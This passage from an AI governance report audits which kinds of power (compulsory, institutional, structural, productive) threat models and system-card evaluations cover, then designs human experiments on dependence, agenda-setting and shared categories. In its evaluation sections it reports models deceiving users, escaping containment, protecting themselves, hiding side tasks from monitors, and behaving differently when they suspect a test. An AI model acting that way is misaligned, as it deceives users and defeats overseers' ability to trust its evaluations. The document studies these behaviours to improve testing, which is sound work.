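| Carlsmith | Many AI systems | Compulsory | Institutional | Systems that people rely on seek power |
| Bales | AI systems | Compulsory | None | Left open: when AI's gain becomes humans' loss |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | AI systems, users or none | Compulsory, institutional | Structural | People can no longer take decisions back |
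| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | None named | Institutional | None | Pressure to act early leads to an attack |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Users, AI systems or none | Compulsory, structural | None | Reliance weakens people's own judgement |
| Stead and Hobbs | One actor or a small group | Compulsory, institutional, structural; productive is borderline | None | Dependence lets the holder dictate terms, then becomes permanent |
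| OpenAI | Users or AI systems | Compulsory | Institutional | AI research outpaces the company's oversight |
| Google | Users or AI systems | Compulsory | Institutional | Faster AI research weakens society's ability to manage risks |
| Anthropic | Users or AI systems | Compulsory | Institutional | A trusted system sabotages work |
| EU Code of Practice | Users or AI systems | Compulsory | Institutional | None stated |

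Ten of the twelve threat models describe compulsory power. Five describe institutional power and another five assume it. Two describe structural power and three assume it. Only one, a borderline case, might describe productive power.

Productive power is therefore the most neglected kind, followed by structural power. Institutional power appears in almost every threat model, but half the time only as background, and those models don't explain how the dependence grows or how anyone would notice it. The gap is widest in the documents with the most practical force, since all four company and EU rows describe only compulsory power. Harmful manipulation is no exception, because deceiving people one by one is also compulsory power.

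These counts come from sorting a hand-picked list only once, so small differences mean little. The four frameworks also aren't independent, since OpenAI wrote one of its documents to satisfy the Code. Adding Forethought's work on coups and Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment wouldn't change the order. Compulsory power would have 11 of 14, institutional power 6 and structural power 3. Productive power would have 2 at most, because Kulveit and colleagues also discuss culture.

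### Why a kind of power is missing

A threat model may omit a kind of power because its writers judged that kind less dangerous, left it to someone else, or never thought of it. Each reason calls for a different response. If they judged it less dangerous, evidence of serious harm should change their judgement. If they left it to others, someone should check that those others have taken it on. If they overlooked it, a letter pointing out the omission may be enough.

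OpenAI gave the first two reasons for dropping persuasion. Google gave a weaker form of the first, since it considers manipulation slower but still tracks it. Anthropic's earlier explanation comes close to a separate reason, difficulty of measurement. Carlsmith gives another reason, which is that he chose to examine one worry closely, while acknowledging that there are many more.

The company frameworks leave out structural and productive power without giving a reason, which makes the omission harder to interpret. It doesn't prove that nobody considered them. The EU Code lists concentration of power among the further risks that companies should consider, though not among the four they must always assess. OpenAI's framework has no category for concentration of power, but the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) argues that commercial competition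 helps to prevent it. A sorter should therefore write "no reason given" and look at what else the organisation has published.

The kind of power also matters for OpenAI's argument about competition. Competing suppliers make it easier for a ministry to leave any one of them, which reduces institutional power. But competition doesn't help officials who have forgotten how to work without AI, and it may push ministries to automate sooner.

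### Should direct control come first?

Speed is a good reason to concentrate on compulsory power. An AI agent can break into a computer system in hours, while a profession takes years to lose a skill. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability. It also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold and required monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes. By November, the company had rated both new models critical for cybersecurity and applied its strongest safeguards so far, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A tax office that slowly becomes dependent on AI is unlikely to cause similar alarm.

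Responsibility for direct harms is also clearer. A developer can refuse to release a model that helps people make weapons, but it can't decide how many officials a government should train. Some direct harms are also permanent, whereas Costello and colleagues found that correcting a false belief promptly can reverse it.

The argument from permanence is the weakest of the three. Many direct harms, such as stolen computing credits, are reversible, and slow changes can become permanent without anyone noticing when. Google's case for treating manipulation as less urgent relies on society's defences, which presumably include a working press and citizens who can judge what they read. Institutional, structural and productive power could all weaken those defences, which would make manipulation more dangerous even if the models had not improved.

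The frameworks can also miss growth in a supplier's institutional power because they depend on capability thresholds. Suppose a model passes every test in January, when three ministries use it, and thirty use it by December. The supplier has much more institutional power, but the model's capabilities are the same, so nothing triggers a new assessment. OpenAI's criteria make this worse because growing dependence is rarely instantaneous and is hard to count in deaths or dollars. It could still qualify as irremediable, but by the time anyone could show that, it would be too late to reverse.

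It makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model next week to put direct control first. Governments have less excuse for doing so, because they can assign responsibility where no one has it now. EU law already requires banks to assess how far they depend on a single technology supplier, and a finance ministry could require its tax office to do the same.

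## Which kinds of power current evaluations test

A finance ministry would learn little from a developer's own tests about how far its tax office depends on that developer's AI model. Developers publish these tests in a system card, a long report that accompanies each major model. An audit of coverage lists the tests in a system card, sorts them by kind of power and counts the tests of each kind. It should also record how long each test runs, whether people take part, and whether the test measures capability, propensity or a real effect.

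### A count of one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good example because it defines its audit metrics one by one. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The 5.2 card still has sections on influence campaigns, the behavioural audit, self-serving bias and honesty, according to the headings listed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

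The count includes tests for behaviour that would deceive, steer, pressure or override a person or organisation. It leaves out tests for general misuse and factual errors, as well as scores that combine many behaviours. It also leaves out tests for hacking and weapons, which mostly concern compulsory power, so including them would increase the imbalance.

That leaves 28 tests, of which 19 are metrics from one automated audit. In the audit, an investigator model puts the tested model through about 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scores every session on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic doesn't sort its tests by kind of power, so one sorter assigned the labels in the table by applying the five steps once. A question mark shows a doubtful case, with the alternative in brackets.

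| Test or metric | Number | Kind of power | Measures | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit: deceiving or flattering the user, or leaving out important facts | 7 | Compulsory | Propensity | Simulated sessions |
| Audit: ignoring limits, bypassing approval, escaping containment, protecting itself, helping to disable safeguards | 5 | Compulsory | Propensity | Simulated sessions |
| Audit: helping with fraud, leaking information, contacting outsiders without permission | 3 | Compulsory | Propensity | Simulated sessions |
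| Audit: helping to undermine democracy | 1 | Compulsory? (institutional) | Propensity | Simulated sessions |
| Audit: favouring itself or its developer | 1 | Institutional? (compulsory) | Propensity | Simulated sessions |
| Audit: supporting the user's autonomy | 1 | Structural? (compulsory) | Propensity | Simulated sessions |
| Audit: repeating government propaganda | 1 | Productive? (compulsory) | Propensity | Simulated sessions |
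| Requests to interfere with elections | 1 | Compulsory | Propensity | One or several messages |
| Asserting what it believes to be false | 1 | Compulsory | Propensity | One answer |
| Using a leaked solution without telling the user | 1 | Compulsory | Propensity | One coding task |
| Running a social media influence campaign | 1 | Compulsory | Capability | Several simulated weeks |
| Hiding a harmful side task from a monitor | 2 | Compulsory | Capability | One long task |
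| Grading more leniently when told that Claude wrote the text | 1 | Institutional | Propensity | One transcript |
| Treating opposing political views evenly | 1 | Productive? (compulsory) | Propensity | One answer |
| Relying on stereotypes to answer questions | 1 | Productive? (institutional) | Propensity | One answer |

The totals depend on what happens to the six doubtful cases.

| Kind of power | Using the first label | Range |
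|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | 22 | 21 to 26 |
| Institutional | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Structural | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Productive | 3 | 0 to 3 |

Of the 28 tests, 25 measure propensity and three measure capability. None measures a real effect on people. Even the influence campaigns targeted users that Claude simulated.

The three entries for productive power are weaker than they appear. Anthropic tested political balance with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, on 150 topics, and Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%. But a model could write two equally good essays, one for higher disability benefits and one against, that both divide claimants into "low-readiness" and "high-readiness". It would get full marks for balance while spreading those labels to readers on both sides. The stereotype test has a similar limit. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful,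 when the text gives no way to tell. A wrong answer shows that the model applied a stereotype, but the test doesn't measure whether anyone adopts it as a result.

The evidence that current evaluations test structural power is also weak. The autonomy metric scores whether the model supports users' independent decisions, but the users are simulated, so it can't measure whether real users lose skills.

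These results apply only to Anthropic and can't be assumed to hold for tests of GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. OpenAI mentions tests in which GPT-6 Astra received requests to help commit fraud or plan violent attacks. Those tests would also involve compulsory power, but a few examples don't show how common such tests are.

### Why the number of tests can mislead

Sixteen of the 22 tests of compulsory power are scores for the same audit sessions, all judged by one model, Claude Mythos 5, so the tests are not independent evidence. If that model tends to miss polite evasions, it will probably miss them when scoring "deception", "important omissions" and "failure to disclose".

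A standard formula shows how quickly such overlap reduces the value of extra tests. If the errors of n tests are all correlated with one another to the same degree ρ, averaging the tests is only as precise as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2 independent tests. The correlation between Anthropic's metrics is unknown, so 0.8 is only an illustration. An auditor can deal with the problem by reporting separate set-ups alongside metrics. Here there are ten set-ups: the audit and nine others. Two of those nine, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, ask nearly the same question and use the same monitor.

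Even when a metric exists, it can detect very little. Anthropic scores nearly every session on every dimension, whatever the session is about. If users grew dependent on the model in 2% of sessions, and the model handled those sessions badly enough to move their scores by six points out of ten, the average over all sessions would move by only 0.12 points. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

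Finally, evaluators may run a test and still not learn what it was meant to show. Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for Californian and EU rules, with two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the upper tier if it can both run a deceptive influence operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over a long period without the target noticing.

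To test this, Anthropic used a variant of Mythos 5.1 with less training to refuse harmful requests. The variant ran campaigns to discourage voters or inflame social divisions on simulated platforms that banned accounts and limited posting. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, in the range for the upper tier. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, because the scores were near the maximum and simulated users can't show whether a person would come to trust the model. That is a fair reading, but no other test in the count comes close to measuring an effect on the public.

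### What other coverage studies found

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), by Prandi and colleagues, is a much larger audit with different categories. They used a language model to match 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU Code of Practice, and checked the model's judgements. More than half of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate, or state invented facts. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

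Anthropic's card seems to contradict this, since it includes several tests of evading oversight. The main reason for the difference is that Prandi and colleagues studied public benchmarks, whereas developers build many of their most alarming tests themselves. A count of questions would also give SHADE-Arena little weight, because it has only 24 tasks while a quiz can have thousands of items, even though each SHADE-Arena task takes an agent many steps.

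The EU categories also describe properties of a model rather than how power reaches people. A set of benchmarks could cover every category and still not test whether officials can work without the model.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 186 reports that developers published with their models, 183 post-release evaluations, and interviews with developers. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and had declined over time in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Academics and non-profit groups covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but outsiders can't report on matters only the developer knows, such as where the training data came from or who moderated it.

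Developers and outside researchers divide the work on structural and productive power in a similar way. Outside researchers measured the Polish doctors' detection rates and the Indian participants' writing, and system cards don't normally include either kind of study. A count of system cards therefore shows what developers check before release, but understates what researchers as a whole have studied. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) described the general pattern. It distinguished tests of a model alone, of people using it, and of its wider effects on society, and found that most were of the model alone.

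Anthropic's 2026 card lists seven possible blind spots in its automated audit: unrealistic scenarios, unrealistic computer environments, very long tasks, groups of agents, languages other than English, behaviour after a jailbreak, and impossible tasks. Anthropic also used Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions. Mythos 5 noted that the list did not mention the audit's thin coverage of rare but serious behaviours, and Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise those well.

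The list is unusually candid, but all seven items concern how a model might behave differently from how it did in the audit, and none concerns what happens to the model's users. Even if Anthropic fixed every item, the count for structural power would still be at most one.

### Instruments for the neglected kinds

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Sturgeon and colleagues, comes closer to testing structural power than most benchmarks do. It scores an assistant on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Language models write the user messages and grade the replies.

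Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for users' agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding the manipulation of values, so a buyer who relied on the overall score could miss this weakness. The benchmark can show that an assistant tends to take decisions away from users, but not that users become less able to decide, because it has no human users and doesn't follow anyone over time.

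A high score on "encouraging learning" isn't always desirable either. Hints suited the Turkish students, but a claimant with a form due at midnight may reasonably want the AI to fill it in. Interpreting the score as a measure of power requires knowing whether the user will need the skill later.

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a regularly updated measure of how much power technology companies, governments, researchers, civil society and other groups have to shape AI. The index would assess organisations rather than conversations. For each group, it would combine the resources behind its power, the means of using that power, the matters it covers and how great it is. The researchers compare the index to the Human Development Index and to the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration.

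Such an index could detect a supplier gaining customers while its model stays the same, which no system card can do. Kim and colleagues have so far proposed only a conceptual framework, the first of ten steps in the handbook they follow for building composite indices. To choose the indicators, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

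Kim and colleagues deliberately limit the index to "power over" and to episodic power, meaning power that some agent exercises. They distinguish this from systemic power, the way social systems give people different capacities. The index would therefore leave out most structural and productive power. It would also leave out any power that an AI system held, because it measures the power of groups of people and organisations.

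Combining several kinds of power into one number can also hide a shift from one kind to another. Suppose a company's score for compulsory power falls from 60 to 20 in a year while its score for institutional power rises from 20 to 60. The average stays at 40, although the company has stopped making threats because it no longer needs to. Kim and colleagues recognise the danger of treating power as one-dimensional. Publishing the separate scores next to the combined one would mostly avoid this problem.

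A third idea is to assess a plan before anyone carries it out. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed models that predict what types of power a plan requires, and how much. If the benefits assistant planned to reorder the queue, for instance, such a model might predict that the plan requires control over 3,000 people's appeals. A manager could then refuse the plan or grant only the permissions the task needs. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this limit on permissions the principle of least privilege, which they borrow from the design of other safety-critical systems.

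Nobody seems to have built the full predictor. The nearest published work is probably the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), in which Pan and colleagues had AI agents play 134 text adventure games and used language models to label the scenes, including for the power a character gained. This shows that models can label some kinds of power in a written story, but a predictor would have to work from a plan in a real organisation, where the text may not mention who depends on the queue.

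Evaluations neglect the other kinds of power even though researchers had already identified related risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika also listed "enfeeblement", in which people lose know-how by handing over too many tasks, and "eroded epistemics", in which misinformation and manipulation make people reason less well. Enfeeblement is close to structural power, and eroded epistemics partly overlaps with productive power. Both were on a research agenda four years before the 2026 system card.

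### When a model suspects a test

Most of the tests in the count measure propensity, so they are informative only if the model behaves as it would elsewhere, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. For the newest Claude models, Anthropic had one model examine the tested model's internal activity and another score each audit transcript for test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness seemed to influence a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

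In about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test, according to a figure quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Considering the possibility differs from acting on it, so this doesn't show a rise from 29% to 43%. But the suspicion was most common in scenarios about matters such as resisting shutdown, where honest answers matter most.

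cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, or in which direction. When Anthropic examined flagged transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1, in some the model privately treated the situation as a test and behaved well, while in others it decided that the environment was fake and complied with a harmful request. Awareness can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

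In one of Anthropic's examples, a user became dependent on the model for emotional support over many simulated months and asked it to make major life decisions. The model declined, and kept directing the user towards friends, family and a therapist. This isn't reassuring evidence about structural power, because readings of the model's internal activity described the conversation as a scoring exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The model might behave just as well with a real user, but this session can't show that it would.

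If a model can tell that it is being tested, its measured rate of bad behaviour could be too low or too high. Suppose a model encourages dependence in 2% of test sessions, suspects a test in 43% of sessions, and never encourages dependence when it suspects one. All the bad behaviour then comes from the other 57% of sessions, where the rate is 2%/0.57, or about 3.5%. The rate with real users could be much higher if the model is most likely to suspect a test in the sessions where it would otherwise encourage dependence. If it instead encouraged dependence only because it thought the user was fake, the rate with real users could be zero.

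OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in September 2026, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The revision added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on test awareness.

### Effects that build up slowly

A realistic test can also end too soon. In Oberman's model, an adviser that would behave well in a 15-round session starts to build reliance if the session has 16 rounds. A short test can miss loss of skill too, even if the model's behaviour never changes. If officials who rely on an assistant lose 1% of their remaining unaided ability each week, the change after one week is too small for most tests to detect, but after two years they keep only about 35% of that ability (0.99¹⁰⁴).

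Simulating a longer period solves part of this problem by showing how a model behaves after hundreds of messages, which Anthropic admits its audit covers thinly. But it doesn't capture officials forgetting how to assess a claim or their colleagues retiring. Only studies that follow real people can measure those changes.

Repeating a short test doesn't help either. A thousand one-week tests of the assistant would give a very precise estimate of what happens in the first week, but they wouldn't measure the officials' ability in the second year.

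## How to build a test for a neglected kind of power

To find out what happens to those officials in the second year, researchers would need to run an experiment on people. They would give an assistant to randomly chosen officials and none to the others, then compare the two groups much later. Random assignment matters because people who take up AI on their own differ from people who don't, and that difference could explain any gap between the groups.

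Nobody seems to have run any of the three experiments below in full, but researchers have come close to each, and the problems they ran into are as instructive as their results.

### An agenda test for institutional power

One test could examine whether letting an AI system order a committee's agenda changes which items the committee decides. Panels of five caseworkers at the benefits agency would each get the same 20 items, including six appeals, and one hour, which is enough time for about 12 items. Half of the panels would get the items in the order the assistant recommends, and each of the others would get its own random order. The test would measure how many of the appeals each panel decides and how many it never opens.

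The test takes an afternoon with invented files. In a real office it should run for about six months, because managers may notice the backlog and correct the order, which would show that the power is limited. The test fails if the chairs ignore the order they receive, or if panels get through all 20 items, because then the order can't keep any item from being discussed. Giving some extra panels an agenda from an experienced clerk would show whether the assistant does worse than ordinary practice.

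*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a flying club's vote on which aircraft to keep, and concluded that controlling the agenda is sometimes enough to control the decision. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* found that members of laboratory committees traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals, whether or not a chair had chosen the order. Any fixed order therefore helps somebody, so each comparison panel needs its own random order.

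*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment with AI. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a real donation budget among three charities. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups held one discussion without AI and two with different AI facilitators. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they changed where the money went. One lowered the share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals look more established by repeating them in their summaries.

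This finding came from an exploratory comparison across nine charities and needs replication. It still shows that a test should measure where money goes, because measures of agreement or satisfaction alone would have missed the shift. Participants preferred the discussions with AI, and many called them more inclusive, although the balance of who spoke had not changed.

AI influence can also improve a committee's decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose among job candidates, with each member holding facts that the others lacked. With an AI facilitator that didn't know who was best, 56.5% of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without one. Because the task had a right answer, the researchers could tell whether the facilitator improved decisions or only changed them. The invented files should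 likewise include some appeals that clearly deserve to succeed. Córdova and colleagues also hand-coded which candidate and fact each of the 3,655 messages mentioned, and the same method would show what a panel never discussed.

### A withdrawal test for structural power

This test would measure whether people who have worked with an assistant for months can still manage without it. The agency would test its new caseworkers on a set of files, then randomly assign them to work with or without the assistant for 12 weeks. Twelve weeks would include far more than the 16 rounds at which Oberman's adviser began to build reliance. Everyone would then work unaided for four weeks, with the caseworkers who never had the assistant as the comparison group.

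Unaided performance is the easiest outcome to measure. Both groups decide the same files in the first days after the withdrawal and again four weeks later. If the gap between the groups closes, the users were only out of practice. If it remains, they have lost a skill or never gained it.

Bargaining position needs another measure. Managers who don't know which group a caseworker was in could read samples of the caseworker's unaided work and say what salary they would offer that person for a job without the assistant. Actual job offers, resignations and refusals of unpaid overtime in the following year would be better evidence but take longer to collect.

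To measure willingness to overrule the assistant, the researchers would give both groups 50 of its drafts, ten with a planted error, and count the corrections. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task in a five-day study of AI advice. Participants had to suggest plausible new uses for a household object, and the researchers checked whether participants accepted impossible ideas from the AI. Everyone in that study talked to an AI system, so it had no comparison group of people who never used one.

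The test fails if the comparison group secretly uses AI, or if the weakest caseworkers in one group resign before the final measurement. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the groups can stop being comparable. Participants worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used AI solved 57% of these, while the others solved 74%.

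But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by copying answers. They excluded 43 of 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of 191 in the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. When they repeated the experiment, they selected people using a test taken before anyone had AI. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions and later removed it, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% and was still statistically significant, but much of the original gap may have come from the experiment's design.

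That session lasted about 15 minutes. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that a much longer withdrawal is practical. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and enforced this with software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became slightly less lonely. Two weeks after the study, its members also reported a stronger sense of competence and autonomy, though only 442 people answered that later survey.

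These results are encouraging about recovery, but they measure feelings, not skill. All the participants already used AI, so the study can't show what earlier use had done to them. They also had to agree to go without AI for $40 a week, and the most dependent users may have declined.

People's willingness to overrule the AI may also change over weeks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that passive agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% by the fourth week. Participants judged news better with the AI's help but did not become better at judging it alone. A test therefore probably needs to run for at least four weeks.

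### A two-assistant test for productive power

Suppose volunteers at local advice centres help unemployed people, and each centre's 50 volunteers discuss their cases in their own forum. At half of the centres, chosen at random, the volunteers get an AI assistant that describes clients by their "readiness". At the other half, the assistant describes clients by the jobs available nearby. The experiment tests whether the volunteers come to share their assistant's categories and keep using them without it. The assistants run for 12 weeks and then stop. Four weeks later, newcomers who have used neither assistant join the forums, and the researchers follow them for another month.

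The outcomes are the words, options and norms that people use unprompted. The volunteers would read about a new client, describe the situation in their own words and list what could be done. A questionnaire that asked them to rate the client's "readiness" would prompt them with the category it was supposed to detect. To study norms, researchers could search the forums for volunteers who correct how a colleague describes a client.

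If the terms disappear once the assistants stop, the claim of productive power has failed a valid test. The test is uninformative if volunteers move between centres or read each other's forums, or if few of them use the assistant.

*Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) provides a good model for the outcome. Pairs of players in groups of up to 50 invented labels for unfamiliar shapes, and shared labels spread through each group. In six extra trials with groups of 24, the researchers planted people, 37% of each group, to push the rare label "sumo" for shapes that others usually called "crab", and the rare label won every time. An organised minority can therefore change a group's categories, and a popular assistant that always uses the same term might have a similar effect.

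Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with AI in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Groups of 24 described one abstract shape over 40 rounds, with AI agents making up between none and three quarters of each group. Groups that were one-eighth agents settled on descriptions such as a sitting rabbit. Groups that were three-quarters agents settled on descriptions in terms of triangles and squares, and their human members agreed less with the description they ended up using.

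The change was large, but there was only one group for each proportion of agents, and groups also differ by chance. In the experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, separate all-human groups of 24 had only 35% of their labels in common. The two-assistant test should follow Guilbeault and colleagues, who ran 15 groups of each size and counted each group as one observation.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) is closer still, because it gave discussion groups different message assistants. One assistant suggested friendlier messages, and the messages its users wrote themselves became friendlier too. This is evidence that an assistant's style can spread beyond the text it supplies, but the researchers measured the effect while people still had the assistant.

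### How many people the tests need

Suppose half of the volunteers would normally list retraining as an option, and the researchers want to detect a change of 5 percentage points. They first have to decide how much error to accept. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the measured difference. If the assistants had no effect, 5% of trials would still produce a significant result.

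The researchers also want 80% statistical power, meaning that if the real change is 5 points, the measured change will pass the bar in 80% of trials. This requires the real change to be 0.84 standard errors above the bar, which is at 1.96 standard errors. So 5 points must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

The standard error depends on the number of people. A yes-or-no answer has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who say yes. This is 0.25 at 50% and almost the same at 55%. With n people in each arm, meaning each of the two groups being compared, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25/n). Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 of these and solving for n gives

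n = 2.80² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 7.84 × 200 = 1,568 people per arm.

The figure of 1,568 people per arm assumes that answers are independent. Volunteers who share a forum influence one another, so the fiftieth answer from one centre adds less information than the first. With a within-group correlation of 0.02, about 2% of the variation in answers comes from differences between centres. For groups of 50, this multiplies the required number of people by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98, the same correction that reduced ten overlapping safety tests to the equivalent of little more than one. Each arm then needs 1,568 × 1.98 ≈ 3,105 people, or 62.1 groups of 50. Rounding up gives 63 centres per arm and 126 in total.

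| Group size | Within-group correlation | Change to detect | People per arm | Groups per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | None | 5 points | 1,568 | None |
| 50 | 0.02 | 5 points | 3,105 | 63 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 5 points | 17,217 | 35 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 5 points | 24,618 | 493 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 25 points | 985 | 20 |

Larger groups help surprisingly little. Even with thousands of people in each, the test would need 32 groups per arm.

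A within-group correlation of 0.02 is also optimistic for productive power. If a category takes hold, people in the same group give more similar answers, so the correlation rises and the test needs more groups. At a correlation of 0.30, it would need 493 groups per arm to detect a 5-point change. But a category that takes hold should also produce a bigger change, and detecting a 25-point change would take 20 groups per arm, plus a few more because the formula underestimates the number needed when there are few groups. A research team with a limited budget should therefore look for large changes in many small communities.

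The test's length also adds to its cost. Parisi and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour. At that rate, a half-hour persuasion trial with 3,136 people, each talking to a model alone as in the earlier trials, would cost about $24,000. The two-assistant test would need 6,300 people for an hour a week over 12 weeks, which would cost about $1.1 million.

A test costs less if each group experiences every condition, as in Parisi and colleagues' experiment, because stable differences between groups then cancel out and fewer groups are needed. An agenda test can give the same panel both kinds of agenda in turn. This would not work for the other two tests, since a caseworker who has lost a skill can't go back to being someone who never had the assistant. Dropouts also make group experiments expensive. Parisi and colleagues calculated that they needed 264 groups to detect the small effect they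 had chosen. They recruited enough people for 265, but had to discard a whole group whenever one member left, and finished with 225.

Ignoring groups altogether makes a result look more certain than it is. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own trial, which assigned whole school classes to different conditions. Trials of the necessary size exist outside AI research. *The Exact Variance of the Average Treatment Effect Estimator* (2025) describes one in India that randomised 314 schools to test whether classroom discussions changed pupils' attitudes to gender equality.

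### Outages, bans and staggered adoption

Researchers can sometimes use an outage or a ban as a natural experiment, because it takes AI away from people who did not choose to give it up. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), natural experiments are more realistic than planned ones, but researchers have less control and often lack data on individual tasks.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is the best-known case. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that productivity fell briefly among Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Beyond Code* (2025) found a 15.2% fall among novices, who had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, and no significant change among experienced users.

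The novices evidently relied on ChatGPT, but this doesn't show that it had made them worse programmers. They might have been just as slow if they had never used it. To find evidence of structural power, a test would have to compare them with equally inexperienced programmers who had never used ChatGPT.

Outages are usually too short to show whether people recover, but an agency can prepare to learn from them. It could keep a sealed set of test files for staff to decide on the day the service fails. Staff would have no time to practise, and the agency would have the task-level data that natural experiments usually lack.

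Staggered adoption lasts longer. If an agency plans to introduce an assistant in 40 offices over two years, it can choose the order at random and use the offices still waiting as the comparison group. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes such a rollout for schools, partly because everyone eventually gets the system, which seems fairer.

Without random assignment, the results are much harder to interpret. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports critics' objections to the Polish colonoscopy study: the patients before and after the change differed, only 19 doctors took part, and some related measures of detection did not fall significantly.

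The comparison group also disappears once everyone has the assistant. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), control classes had to wait at least one term, and all their instructors adopted AI in the next term they taught. That trial could measure changes within a term, but an agency that wants to measure slower changes would have to leave a few offices without the assistant for years and pay them for the inconvenience.

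### Consent when a whole group is the subject

In a field experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, researchers had AI accounts argue with users who did not know they were talking to machines. Some accounts claimed professional identities or identities linked to trauma. The experiment ended after moderators, users and Reddit's administrators objected. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the comments, argues that individual consent may not be enough when an experiment can harm a community, and suggests consulting the community as well.

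This applies most strongly to the two-assistant test. A volunteer can consent to use an assistant, but the client that volunteer later describes as "low-readiness" has not consented. Debriefing is also less effective than in persuasion trials. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the researchers warned participants beforehand that information might be inaccurate, and corrected the false claims before participants left. A category isn't false in the way a claim can be, and people outside the test may already be using it when the test ends. The safest choice is to compare two descriptions that commercial assistants already use, and to let each centre's members and clients reject the test or end it early.

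The other two tests put different people at risk. An experiment should not leave a real appeal unread, so any appeal a panel misses twice should go to the top of the next agenda. Caseworkers should know from the start that the assistant may disappear, even if they don't know when. They may also find it hard to refuse a study run by their employer, so an outside body should collect consent and keep individual results from managers. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone, including people who dropped out, and let them ask for their data to be deleted.

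### Results that would justify action

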